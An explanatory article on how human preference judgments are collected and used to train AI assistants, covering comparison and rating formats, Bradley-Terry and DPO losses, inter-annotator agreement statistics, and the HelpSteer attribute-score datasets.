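# How human preference judgments are elicited for training AI assistants: comparison formats, rating scales and annotation interfaces

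## What choices does an annotation format involve, and how does a label become training data?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that learn part of their behaviour from people's judgments of their answers. Companies pay annotators to judge responses that a model has written, then train the model towards the responses the annotators preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An annotation format specifies how many responses annotators see, what question they are asked, and which answers they can give.

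Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments and use them to fit a reward model, which scores any response numerically. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI researchers developed this procedure for language models between 2019 and 2022, starting with short continuations and summaries. Developers now also train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and use AI models to make some of the comparisons. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is unknown.

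The argument for collecting judgments is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one. They could also give other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations or corrections. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers on the subject in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and regard pairwise comparison, the standard format for language models, as very limited. It nonetheless has the longest record of any format.

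### One judgment, from the screen to the data file

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reproduces the screen and instructions used in Anthropic's early data collection. The annotator types a message to the model, and two responses appear. A row of buttons below them runs from a strong preference for response A to a strong preference for response B, in eight steps by Lambert's count. The annotator clicks one, and the conversation continues from the preferred response. Each conversation includes about four of these comparisons. If the two responses seem equally good or equally bad, the instructions recommend a button near the middle.

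The researchers then discarded every comparison with the weakest preference rating. For each remaining comparison, they kept only the conversation so far, the chosen response and the rejected response. They did not keep the strength of the preference, so a click on the far left of the scale produced the same record as a click somewhat left of centre.

Other teams made nearly all of these choices differently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed annotators four responses at a time, so that each reading of the prompt produced more than one comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses. Annotators can also rate each response on its own. Ziegler and colleagues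 started that way, with scores from 1 to 10, but stopped partly because good annotators used the numbers differently and because scores drifted as the model changed.

A comparison can also use a scale. Lambert describes a five-point version, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", alongside the eight-point one. Only a scale with an odd number of points has a middle option for a tie, so the choice of how many points to use partly determines whether annotators can record one. A designer can also put a separate "tie" button beside two plain choices, as the public comparison site Arena does.

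Formats also differ in the question annotators answer. Bai and colleagues asked a single overall question in each of two tasks. In one, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, and in the other, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour, they chose the more harmful one. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rate each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and also to answer eleven yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it made things up and whether it gave harmful advice.

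Layout is the choice with the least evidence behind it, and Lambert calls interface design more an art than a science. Ouyang's annotators judged each response individually before ranking the whole set on a separate screen. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators write down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the original post. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the post might have missed.

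### The Bradley-Terry model and the standard loss

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. To train it on choices, developers need a rule that connects the numbers to the choices. The Bradley-Terry model is that rule. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

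$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the formula predicts a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer either one. With a gap of 1, the chance of preferring the higher-scored response is 73%, and with a gap of 2 it is 88%. The predicted chance never reaches 100%, which allows for annotators who disagree or make mistakes.

The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to what the annotator actually chose:

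$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.4 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap of 1 gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If the annotator had picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Less expected labels have a larger effect on the adjustment, in proportion to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A mistaken click on an easy pair therefore affects the model more than a correct one, which is one reason label quality matters so much.

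The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. For the same reason, a comparison doesn't show whether both responses were bad. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often only the better of the options available and may be wrong.

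Bai and colleagues tested the formula against real annotators' choices by checking how often their reward model agreed with the human choice at each size of score gap. The results matched the formula very closely on helpfulness data, while the model was slightly under-confident on mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data. They were more doubtful that all responses fit on a single scale. If A scores 2 above B and B scores 2 above C, the model must score A 4 above C, which implies a 98% preference for A, but they expected the true gap to be smaller.

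Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It starts from two copies of the assistant, one frozen as a reference and one in training. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the copy in training to its probability under the frozen copy, multiplied by a constant β that the developer sets. If β is 0.1 and the logarithm has risen to 6 for the chosen response and fallen to −4 for the rejected one, the scores differ by 0.1 × 10, or 1, and the predicted preference is again 73%. The loss is the standard one, and its gradient changes the assistant directly. DPO uses the same chosen and rejected pairs from annotators, so nearly everything about the format matters as much for DPO as for a reward model.

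### How much of the label survives

Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce richer labels to "chosen" and "rejected". A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Developers can also make pairs from separate ratings by matching the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta changed how it used the strength of annotators' preferences in training. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators made over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and marked the strength of each preference, which the developers used to set a margin in the loss. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators chose among four strengths, but the developers dropped the margin and trained only on pairs rated at the top two.

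| Source | Annotator's task | Tie option | What the loss uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Pick the best of four | None | The pick, against the other three |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Compare two on a nine-point confidence scale | Annotators can express indifference | Chosen and rejected |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rate each response 1–7 with yes-or-no items, then rank four to nine | Encouraged | Every untied pair in the ranking |
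| Bai and colleagues | Compare two on an eight-step scale | None, but middle buttons for near-equal pairs | Pairs above the weakest strength, all weighted equally |
| *Llama 2* | Compare two and mark strength | Lowest label includes "unsure" | Chosen and rejected, with a margin |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Compare two and mark one of four strengths | None among the four labels | Pairs marked "better" or "significantly better" |

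There is less public documentation after these. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have published both all of their human preference data and the methods for collecting it.

As the last column shows, preference strength can determine which pairs the model learns from even when it doesn't enter the formula. Bai and colleagues had no tie button, but they told annotators to put near-equal pairs in the middle and then dropped the weakest preferences, which is close to having one. Such filtering is popular, but its benefit is uncertain. Stiennon and colleagues found low-confidence labels less useful than confident ones but still better to keep than to leave out. Filtering also discards more paid-for labels as the assistant improves. In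 the *Llama 2* data, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels rose sharply from batch to batch because the improving model gave annotators two good responses to choose between.

### Agreement, and what it leaves out

Most of these judgments have no answer key, so researchers check them by giving the same item to several people. The simplest statistic is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way. This percentage is hard to interpret by itself, because two people choosing at random between two buttons will agree half the time.

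Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed above chance and divides it by the most that was possible above chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}$$

With 70% raw agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. If both annotators choose the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68%, and the same 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

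Correcting agreement rates for chance matters whenever formats differ. Ziegler and colleagues report that annotators agreed 46% of the time on the best of four summaries, where chance gives 25%. Stiennon and colleagues report 72% for pairs of summaries of the same kind of Reddit post. Corrected for chance, taking 50% as the chance rate for pairs, these figures become about 0.28 and 0.44, a smaller but still real difference. Stiennon and colleagues had also trained their annotators much more closely. On the same assumption, the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between their own researchers and their annotators becomes about 0.26.

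Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, which is too harsh for a rating scale. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a 2 against a 3 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16, and compares the total with the total expected by chance. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators rate responses from Anthropic's data on a five-point scale, with two annotators per response. The two ratings matched in only 36% of cases but differed by a single point in another 36%. Weighted kappa was 0.48, which most researchers would call moderate.

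Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators. For larger groups, or when not every annotator labelled every item, researchers usually use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. They choose how to measure the distance between labels based on whether the labels are categories, ranks or numbers. Alpha is negative when annotators disagree more than chance would produce. Dsouza and Kovatchev got −0.69 on comparisons selected because their annotators disagreed on them most, so a low value was expected.

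All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether an item gets the same label when someone judges it again. Validity is whether the label captures what the developer wanted to know. Annotators can agree on a label that doesn't capture this. For example, Bai and colleagues' annotators often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. The same distinction came up when Dsouza and Kovatchev had their annotators judge the same responses a second time, as pairs. Weighted kappa for the pairs was 0.43, close to the figure for ratings, but the two sets of labels matched only moderately. The researchers suspect that the two formats measure different things.

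## Do ratings and direct comparisons give the same answer?

Developers can find the better of two responses by asking annotators to compare them directly or to rate each one separately, and they often treat the two methods as interchangeable. If Dsouza and Kovatchev are right that the two methods measure different things, what an assistant learns depends on which one its developers used. Several teams have collected both kinds of judgment for the same items. Their results look contradictory, partly because the teams counted different things.

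### The case for each format

The argument for comparisons goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published the law of comparative judgment in 1927. Thurstone assumed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time someone considers it. Impressions of item A vary around an average a, and impressions of item B around an average b, both in a bell curve. Someone comparing the two picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions vary independently and by the same amount σ, and the probability of picking A is

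$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{a - b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. If A's average is higher by one σ, people should pick A about 76% of the time. Researchers can also run the calculation backwards, from how often people pick A to how far apart the two items are. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way with a slightly different curve.

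Annotators who compare responses directly don't need to agree on what a rating of 4 means. One annotator might rate two responses 5 and 4, and a stricter one might rate them 3 and 2, but both would choose the same response. Thurstone's formula doesn't imply that comparisons are easier or more reliable than ratings, although researchers often cite him for that view.

Ratings measure how good a response is, which comparisons cannot do. They can also be compared across prompts, so a developer can look for the kinds of prompt where the assistant scores badly, or discard every response rated below 3. Developers can also correct for strict and lenient annotators by subtracting each annotator's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings, a correction that has no equivalent for comparisons.

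To train a reward model on ratings, developers usually use regression, which penalises the squared error:

$$\text{loss} = (\text{predicted rating} - \text{annotator's rating})^2$$

If an annotator rated a response 4 and the model predicted 3.2, the squared-error loss is 0.64. The prediction can be read on its own as a rating, whereas a Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

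### Do annotators agree more in one format?

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested both ratings and direct comparisons on German-to-English translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5. Another fourteen compared the same translations in 400 pairs and could answer "no preference". The researchers picked pairs that were similar in length but different in quality, and they repeated some items to see whether each student gave the same answer twice.

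Two of the researchers later cited this study as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures describe only part of the data, as the original results make clear:

| Labels included | Alpha, ratings | Alpha, comparisons |
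|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All labels, corrected for strict and lenient annotators | 0.28 | Not possible |
| Only the more self-consistent annotators | 0.51 (8 of 16 kept) | 0.39 (5 of 14 kept) |
| Without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

On the full data, alpha was about the same for both formats. Ratings had the higher alpha after the researchers dropped half of the students who gave ratings and nine of the fourteen who made comparisons. When they dropped disputed items instead, comparisons had a slightly higher alpha. The ratings in both filtered rows were also corrected for strictness. Alpha is not quite the same statistic in the two columns, because the researchers treated ratings as numbers and comparisons as ranks. The difference between 0.51 and 0.39 therefore does not show a general advantage for ratings.

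The students who compared translations were more consistent with themselves than those who rated them, with an average alpha of 0.51 versus 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found their task a little easier, but they did not agree with each other more than the raters did. They had trouble when two translations were similar or similarly bad, and Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that each student's own way of deciding such cases then had more influence on the judgments.

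In a recent study of Chinese paintings, experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 paintings in both formats, with five experts for each of three categories of painting. The experts scored five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, from 1 to 5, and compared 612 pairs of paintings in each category on each quality. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts produce the same ranking and 0 when their rankings show no agreement, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

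Each expert rated each painting once per quality but compared it with others about 24 times. The researchers report that comparisons still did better when the number of judgments was equal. However, a five-point scale can only sort 50 paintings into five groups, so part of the advantage may come from the finer ranking that comparisons allow.

This result also seems unlikely to apply to AI assistants. The experts could compare any two paintings in a category, which linked all 50 into one ranking, but annotators of AI responses compare answers to the same prompt, often only two. For text, neither Kreutzer and colleagues nor Dsouza and Kovatchev found that annotators clearly agreed more in one format than in the other.

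### Do the two formats pick the same response?

Annotators can agree with one another equally well in both formats and still favour different responses in each. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others compared them in pairs and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the labels of three. They then checked whether the ratings and comparisons favoured the same response.

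The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction puts the human figure at 58%, but its results show that 58% is the figure for GPT-3.5, which the researchers also used as an annotator.) This sounds as though most preferences flip when the format changes. Most of the mismatches were in fact ties in one format and not the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results break down in the same way:

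| Outcome for a pair | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 60% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 12% |

The share of pairs with opposite winners is similar in the two studies. Much of the gap between 40.6% and 60% comes from ties, which were more common in Bansal and colleagues' data. In their study, 41% of pairs tied when workers rated the responses and 31% tied when workers compared them directly, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators had no preference in 20% of comparisons. How often ratings tie depends on how many points the scale has and how many responses score near the top. About 80% of the Alpaca responses scored above the midpoint. Two responses that both get a 6 may still differ enough for someone to prefer one.

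Even so, opposite winners are not rare. In Bansal and colleagues' study, ratings and direct comparisons both produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winners were opposite in about a third of those pairs.

The studies also differ in who did the judging. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave both formats to the same people at different times. Bansal and colleagues used a separate group for each format, although Zhao and colleagues describe the study as if the annotators had been the same. The 59.4% therefore includes ordinary disagreement between people. To measure that disagreement, Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found a 62.7% match. Their ratings and comparisons match 63.1% of the time under the same scoring.

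So changing both the people and the format produced about as much mismatch as changing only the people. This suggests that much of the 59.4% has little to do with format, though the test is inexact because one worker's label is noisier than three combined. Labels assigned at random in the same proportions would score about 56% on this measure, so both matches are weak.

Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings for two responses shown together and compared them with ratings for the same responses shown singly. The orderings differed for 58% of the 500 pairs, although both formats asked for a score from 1 to 7. They believe that annotators pay attention to different qualities when they can see an alternative. If so, whether annotators see the responses side by side matters more than whether they answer with a score or a choice. Noise could also explain much of the difference.

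Some evidence suggests that people judge differently in the two formats. The researchers asked annotators to explain their answers for 50 instructions, again with separate groups for rating and comparing. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, with several rules about how to name two people in it. Neither response followed the rules. Two of the three annotators who compared the responses chose the longer one, and one of them liked that it had turned the task into a riddle. The annotators who rated the longer response on its own gave it 2, 1 and 2 because it broke so many rules. They gave the other response 4, 4 and 5.

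It is less clear which qualities each format favours in general. According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators rate dense responses higher but favour accuracy when they compare. In the fill-in-the-blank example, they did the opposite. The more reliable finding is that ratings and comparisons tend to conflict when responses are similar in quality. The ratings differed by an average of 1.28 points when annotators favoured different responses in the two formats, compared with 1.58 when they favoured the same one.

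### A closer match when the same people do both at once

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA found much closer agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators received a prompt with two responses and rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. In the same task, they then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged each pair.

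The strength of the preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev calculated nearly the same statistic for their annotators and got 0.55. Within each study, the same people used both formats, so something other than a change of annotators must explain the gap between the two correlations.

Timing is one likely reason. Wang and colleagues' annotators compared the two responses just after rating them, and most people would try not to contradict themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators did the two tasks at different times, with the items in a new order. Wang and colleagues also cleaned the comparisons. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar answers, and they dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart. This raised the weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation of 0.90 is based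 on cleaned averages, and one person's answers on two different days would probably match less well.

In the same data, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This seems to favour comparisons, and Wang and colleagues take it as support for the idea that comparisons pick up differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. That is plausible, since an annotator may think two responses both deserve a 3 and still prefer one.

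Chance could also account for some of it. If annotators had no real preference and picked one of the two "slightly better" options at random, averaging the three most similar answers and rounding the result would still produce a winner 25% of the time with three annotators and 63% with four. With five, it would always produce one, because at least three must pick the same option. The 45.5% does not show how often a new group of annotators would prefer the same response.

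### Which labels train the better model?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on their ratings by regression and another on their comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then checked how well each model's scores for new translations tracked the amount of editing needed to match a human version. The correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on comparisons. Training the translation system with the ratings model raised its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1, while training it with the comparison model raised the score to 27.8.

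Better human labels probably don't explain the gap, which was even larger when the researchers replaced the students' labels with simulated ones from an automatic measure. With those labels, the correlations were 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. The researchers suspect that the models, especially those trained on comparisons, fitted their very small dataset too closely. A few hundred comparisons may be too few to learn from.

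HelpSteer2-Preference gave a more relevant test, with a much larger model and thousands of labels for the same prompts and responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and scored them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one response marked as better. A model passes an item if it gives that response the higher score.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
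| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 91.5 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 92.7 |

Regression did better overall. It beat plain Bradley-Terry by about four points on safety and on the harder chat questions, but trailed it by two points on mathematics and code. With a loss that gives more weight to strong preferences, Bradley-Terry reached 92.7 on its own. The researchers concluded that the format matters little as long as the training uses everything the annotators recorded.

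They also concluded that the two kinds of label complement each other, but this depends on the loss. Plain Bradley-Terry training did better when it started from the regression model, but the result was still slightly worse than the regression model alone. Only the version that weighted strong preferences more heavily improved on the regression model, scoring 93.7.

Zhao and colleagues combined the formats in another way, using comparisons to order the paintings and fixing the scale with ratings on which the experts closely agreed. Adding these fixed points reduced the difference between the results of two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.28 to 0.16 on the 1-to-5 scale.

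A model trained on ratings also keeps their main advantage, which is that each score has a set meaning. Wang and colleagues' regression model typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from about −33 to 3, with no set meaning. A set meaning makes no difference when choosing the better of two responses, but a developer needs the ratings to throw out bad responses across a whole dataset.

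RewardBench is unreliable for comparing scores this close together. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, called it "no longer relevant" for the best recent reward models, some of which already scored above 95%. The better responses to mathematics prompts put their answers in a different format from the worse ones, so a model could pick the better response by recognising the format. In some of the harder chat questions, GPT-4 had labelled which response was better. Both flaws affect parts of the benchmark where regression and plain Bradley-Terry had differed. For the new dataset, the team asked annotators only for comparisons.

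Which reward model does better can also depend on whether evaluators rate responses or compare them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few human ones. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people judged its choices against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses instead, the gains over using no reward model were 5.0 points with the one trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons.

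The researchers concluded that an evaluation favours the model trained on feedback in the same format. With human judges, that model led by 5.9 points in one format but only 0.7 in the other. The pattern was stronger when GPT-3.5 did the judging. It also remained when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the choice of loss does not explain it.

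RewardBench only tests which of two responses a model scores higher, so on this account the models that Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons should have done better than the one trained on ratings. But the ratings model did at least as well as the comparison models that started from scratch. Either the effect is weaker for larger models and human labels, or collecting both formats in one sitting made the two sets of labels too similar for the effect to appear.

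## What do separate scores for each quality add?

Neither a choice between two responses nor a single rating records the annotator's reasons. If annotators tend to prefer longer answers because those contain more facts, a reward model can learn to reward length instead of facts. Some developers therefore collect attribute scores, which are separate ratings of named qualities such as correctness or verbosity. These scores could make a reward model more accurate or give developers more control over what the assistant learns, though so far the evidence is better for control.

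### Five ratings for each response

About 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses for *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), scoring each from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response. Correctness covers accuracy and completeness, and coherence covers clarity and consistency. Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert, and verbosity runs from terse to long-winded. A high score for complexity or verbosity is neither good nor bad in itself. Annotators judge verbosity against what the prompt calls for, so two responses of the same length can get different scores.

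Only one annotator rated each of these responses, so the team could not measure agreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five attributes but had at least three people rate each response. The table gives each attribute's quadratic-weighted kappa in HelpSteer2 and its correlation with helpfulness in both datasets.

| Attribute | Kappa, first labels | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness, *HelpSteer* | Correlation with helpfulness, *HelpSteer2* |
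|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Agreement on the first labels was low, especially for coherence. In response, the team and its annotation company clarified the guidelines, for example on whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. They filtered the ratings much as they later filtered the comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, keeping the three closest ratings for each sample and then dropping the 10% of samples with the widest spread in helpfulness. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

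The final kappas therefore overstate how well a new group of annotators would agree, especially on helpfulness, because the last filter selected directly for agreement on it. But the coherence scores were lopsided, averaging 3.64 out of 4, which lowers kappa even if annotators rarely differ by much.

### From five scores to one reward

A reward model for attributes has five outputs instead of one. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with the same squared-error loss as for a single rating, averaged over the five attributes. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

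$$r = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3 + w_4 s_4 + w_5 s_5$$

An example from the *HelpSteer2* guidelines shows how much the weights matter. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks for a yes or no answer on whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. One response is just "No", and the other says so in a full sentence. The table shows the guidelines' ratings for both responses, with the weights the team used to test its 70-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench.

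| Attribute | Weight | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 2 |
| **Reward** | | **7.6** | **6.7** |

The one-word answer wins by 0.9. If the developer changes the verbosity weight from −0.4 to +0.1, the full sentence gains a point and wins 7.7 to 7.6. The full sentence wins at any verbosity weight above 0.05. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of weight determines which response the assistant learns to imitate.

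The team chose the weights by searching for the combination that scored best on RewardBench, not from the annotators' ratings. This search gave complexity a positive weight. In the example, the full sentence earns an extra 0.55 for slightly more complex language, although a reader would not count that in its favour.

The team trained the assistant using a simpler sum that left out complexity and verbosity. For the first round of DPO, the team chose the better response in each pair by helpfulness alone. It discarded pairs with equal helpfulness scores, about 29% of the training set, even though the other attributes could have separated some of them.

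### Do annotators judge the qualities separately?

People who form a good overall impression tend to rate every quality highly. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that military officers' ratings of their men's separate traits were too closely correlated to be believable. If the same thing happens with attribute scores, an annotator who likes a response will give it high scores for correctness and coherence without checking either, and five scores will provide much less information than five independent judgments would.

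The correlations in the *HelpSteer* data are consistent with a halo effect. Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation, 0.8525), while correctness and the other three attributes together explain 73.0%. Wang and colleagues took the 73.0% as a sign that the four attributes fully account for what makes a response helpful, but three of them add almost nothing to the prediction once a developer knows the correctness score.

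In *HelpSteer2* the overlap is even larger, and a rough calculation shows how large. If kappa works approximately like a correlation, a kappa of 0.79 between two annotators implies that the average of three annotators' helpfulness ratings should correlate at

$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

with the average from three other annotators. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness, rated by the same people, is 0.94. So the correctness scores predict the helpfulness scores at least as well as a second group's helpfulness ratings would. Annotators who rate a response too generously on one attribute must usually do so on the other as well.

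This still does not prove a halo effect. The definitions of helpfulness and correctness overlap, since the guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating and count missing information against correctness. Good models also tend to write responses that are good in several ways. And an annotator who misses a factual error will rate both attributes too high even without a halo effect. Neither dataset had a different group of annotators rate each attribute, which would be a better test because one person's overall impression could not affect all the scores.

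The near-zero correlation for verbosity does not rule out a halo effect either. Neither end of the verbosity scale is better, so an annotator who likes a response has no reason to rate it as more or less verbose.

The overlap makes it harder for a developer to tell why a response scored poorly. A low correctness score may mean that the response contains a factual error, or only that the annotator disliked it or thought it left something out. Under the guidelines, annotators also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information, missing key information or repetition, which give a more specific reason than a score of 2.

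### Do the extra scores make the reward model more accurate?

The most direct test is in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang and colleagues trained one regression model on helpfulness alone, which scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and another on all five attributes, which scored 92.4. The five-attribute model did better on the harder chat questions (85.5 to 84.2) and worse in the other three categories.

The five-attribute model scored 0.6 points lower, even though the team chose its weights by searching on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 for each attribute. Those values included a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so a poor choice of weights cannot explain the result. Learning to predict four extra scores may have made the model slightly worse at predicting helpfulness. The gap could also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra scores helped.

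The earlier *HelpSteer* paper seemed to show that every attribute helps. Wang and colleagues trained an assistant on all five attributes, then repeated the training, leaving out one each time. They tested each version on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The full version scored 7.54, and leaving out any one attribute lowered the score to between 6.92 and 7.17.

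However, leaving out all five attributes gave 6.90, almost the same as leaving out correctness alone. If each attribute contributed separately, removing five should lower the score much more than removing one. Much of each drop is therefore probably ordinary variation between training runs, unless the attributes help only as a complete set, which seems unlikely.

Better data made a much bigger difference. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on each dataset, with the same five attributes and loss. It scored 66.1 on RewardBench with the *HelpSteer* data and 88.8 with *HelpSteer2*. The attribute scheme can't explain the gain because it didn't change. *HelpSteer2* had several annotators per response and much heavier filtering, but it also had different prompts and responses from stronger models, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most.

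### Control over the assistant's style

Attribute scores are more clearly useful when a developer wants to change how the assistant writes. *HelpSteer* used a method called SteerLM. A model trained on the annotators' ratings first scores a large collection of existing responses. The developer then trains the assistant to produce each response from its prompt and scores. Afterwards, the developer can put any scores in front of a new prompt and get a response to match.

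The verbosity setting worked much better than the complexity setting. When Wang and colleagues raised the verbosity setting, the average response grew from 422 characters to 1,125. Raising the complexity setting moved the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1 on the American school scale. A helpfulness-only reward model has no such settings, although a developer could get some of the same effect by asking for a shorter answer in the prompt.

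Later researchers have reused the attributes for the same purpose. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) treats different mixes of the five *HelpSteer2* scores as different users' preferences and tests how well a model adapts to each mix. *ORBIT* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to try to make responses more helpful, more coherent and shorter at the same time. It takes its questions from *HelpSteer* but derives the adjustments from pairs of contrasting prompts rather than from the ratings. MAT-Steer, a method it is tested against, uses the ratings only to pick 500 good and 500 bad examples of each attribute. Steering an assistant's style may therefore need far fewer human attribute scores than these datasets contain, and perhaps none.

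### Weights that change with the prompt

Annotators' explanations for their choices suggest that an attribute's importance, or the direction of its effect, can vary between prompts. A fixed weight can't reflect this variation. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations that annotators wrote in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators discussed correctness in about 61% of them, verbosity in 24% and complexity in 8%.

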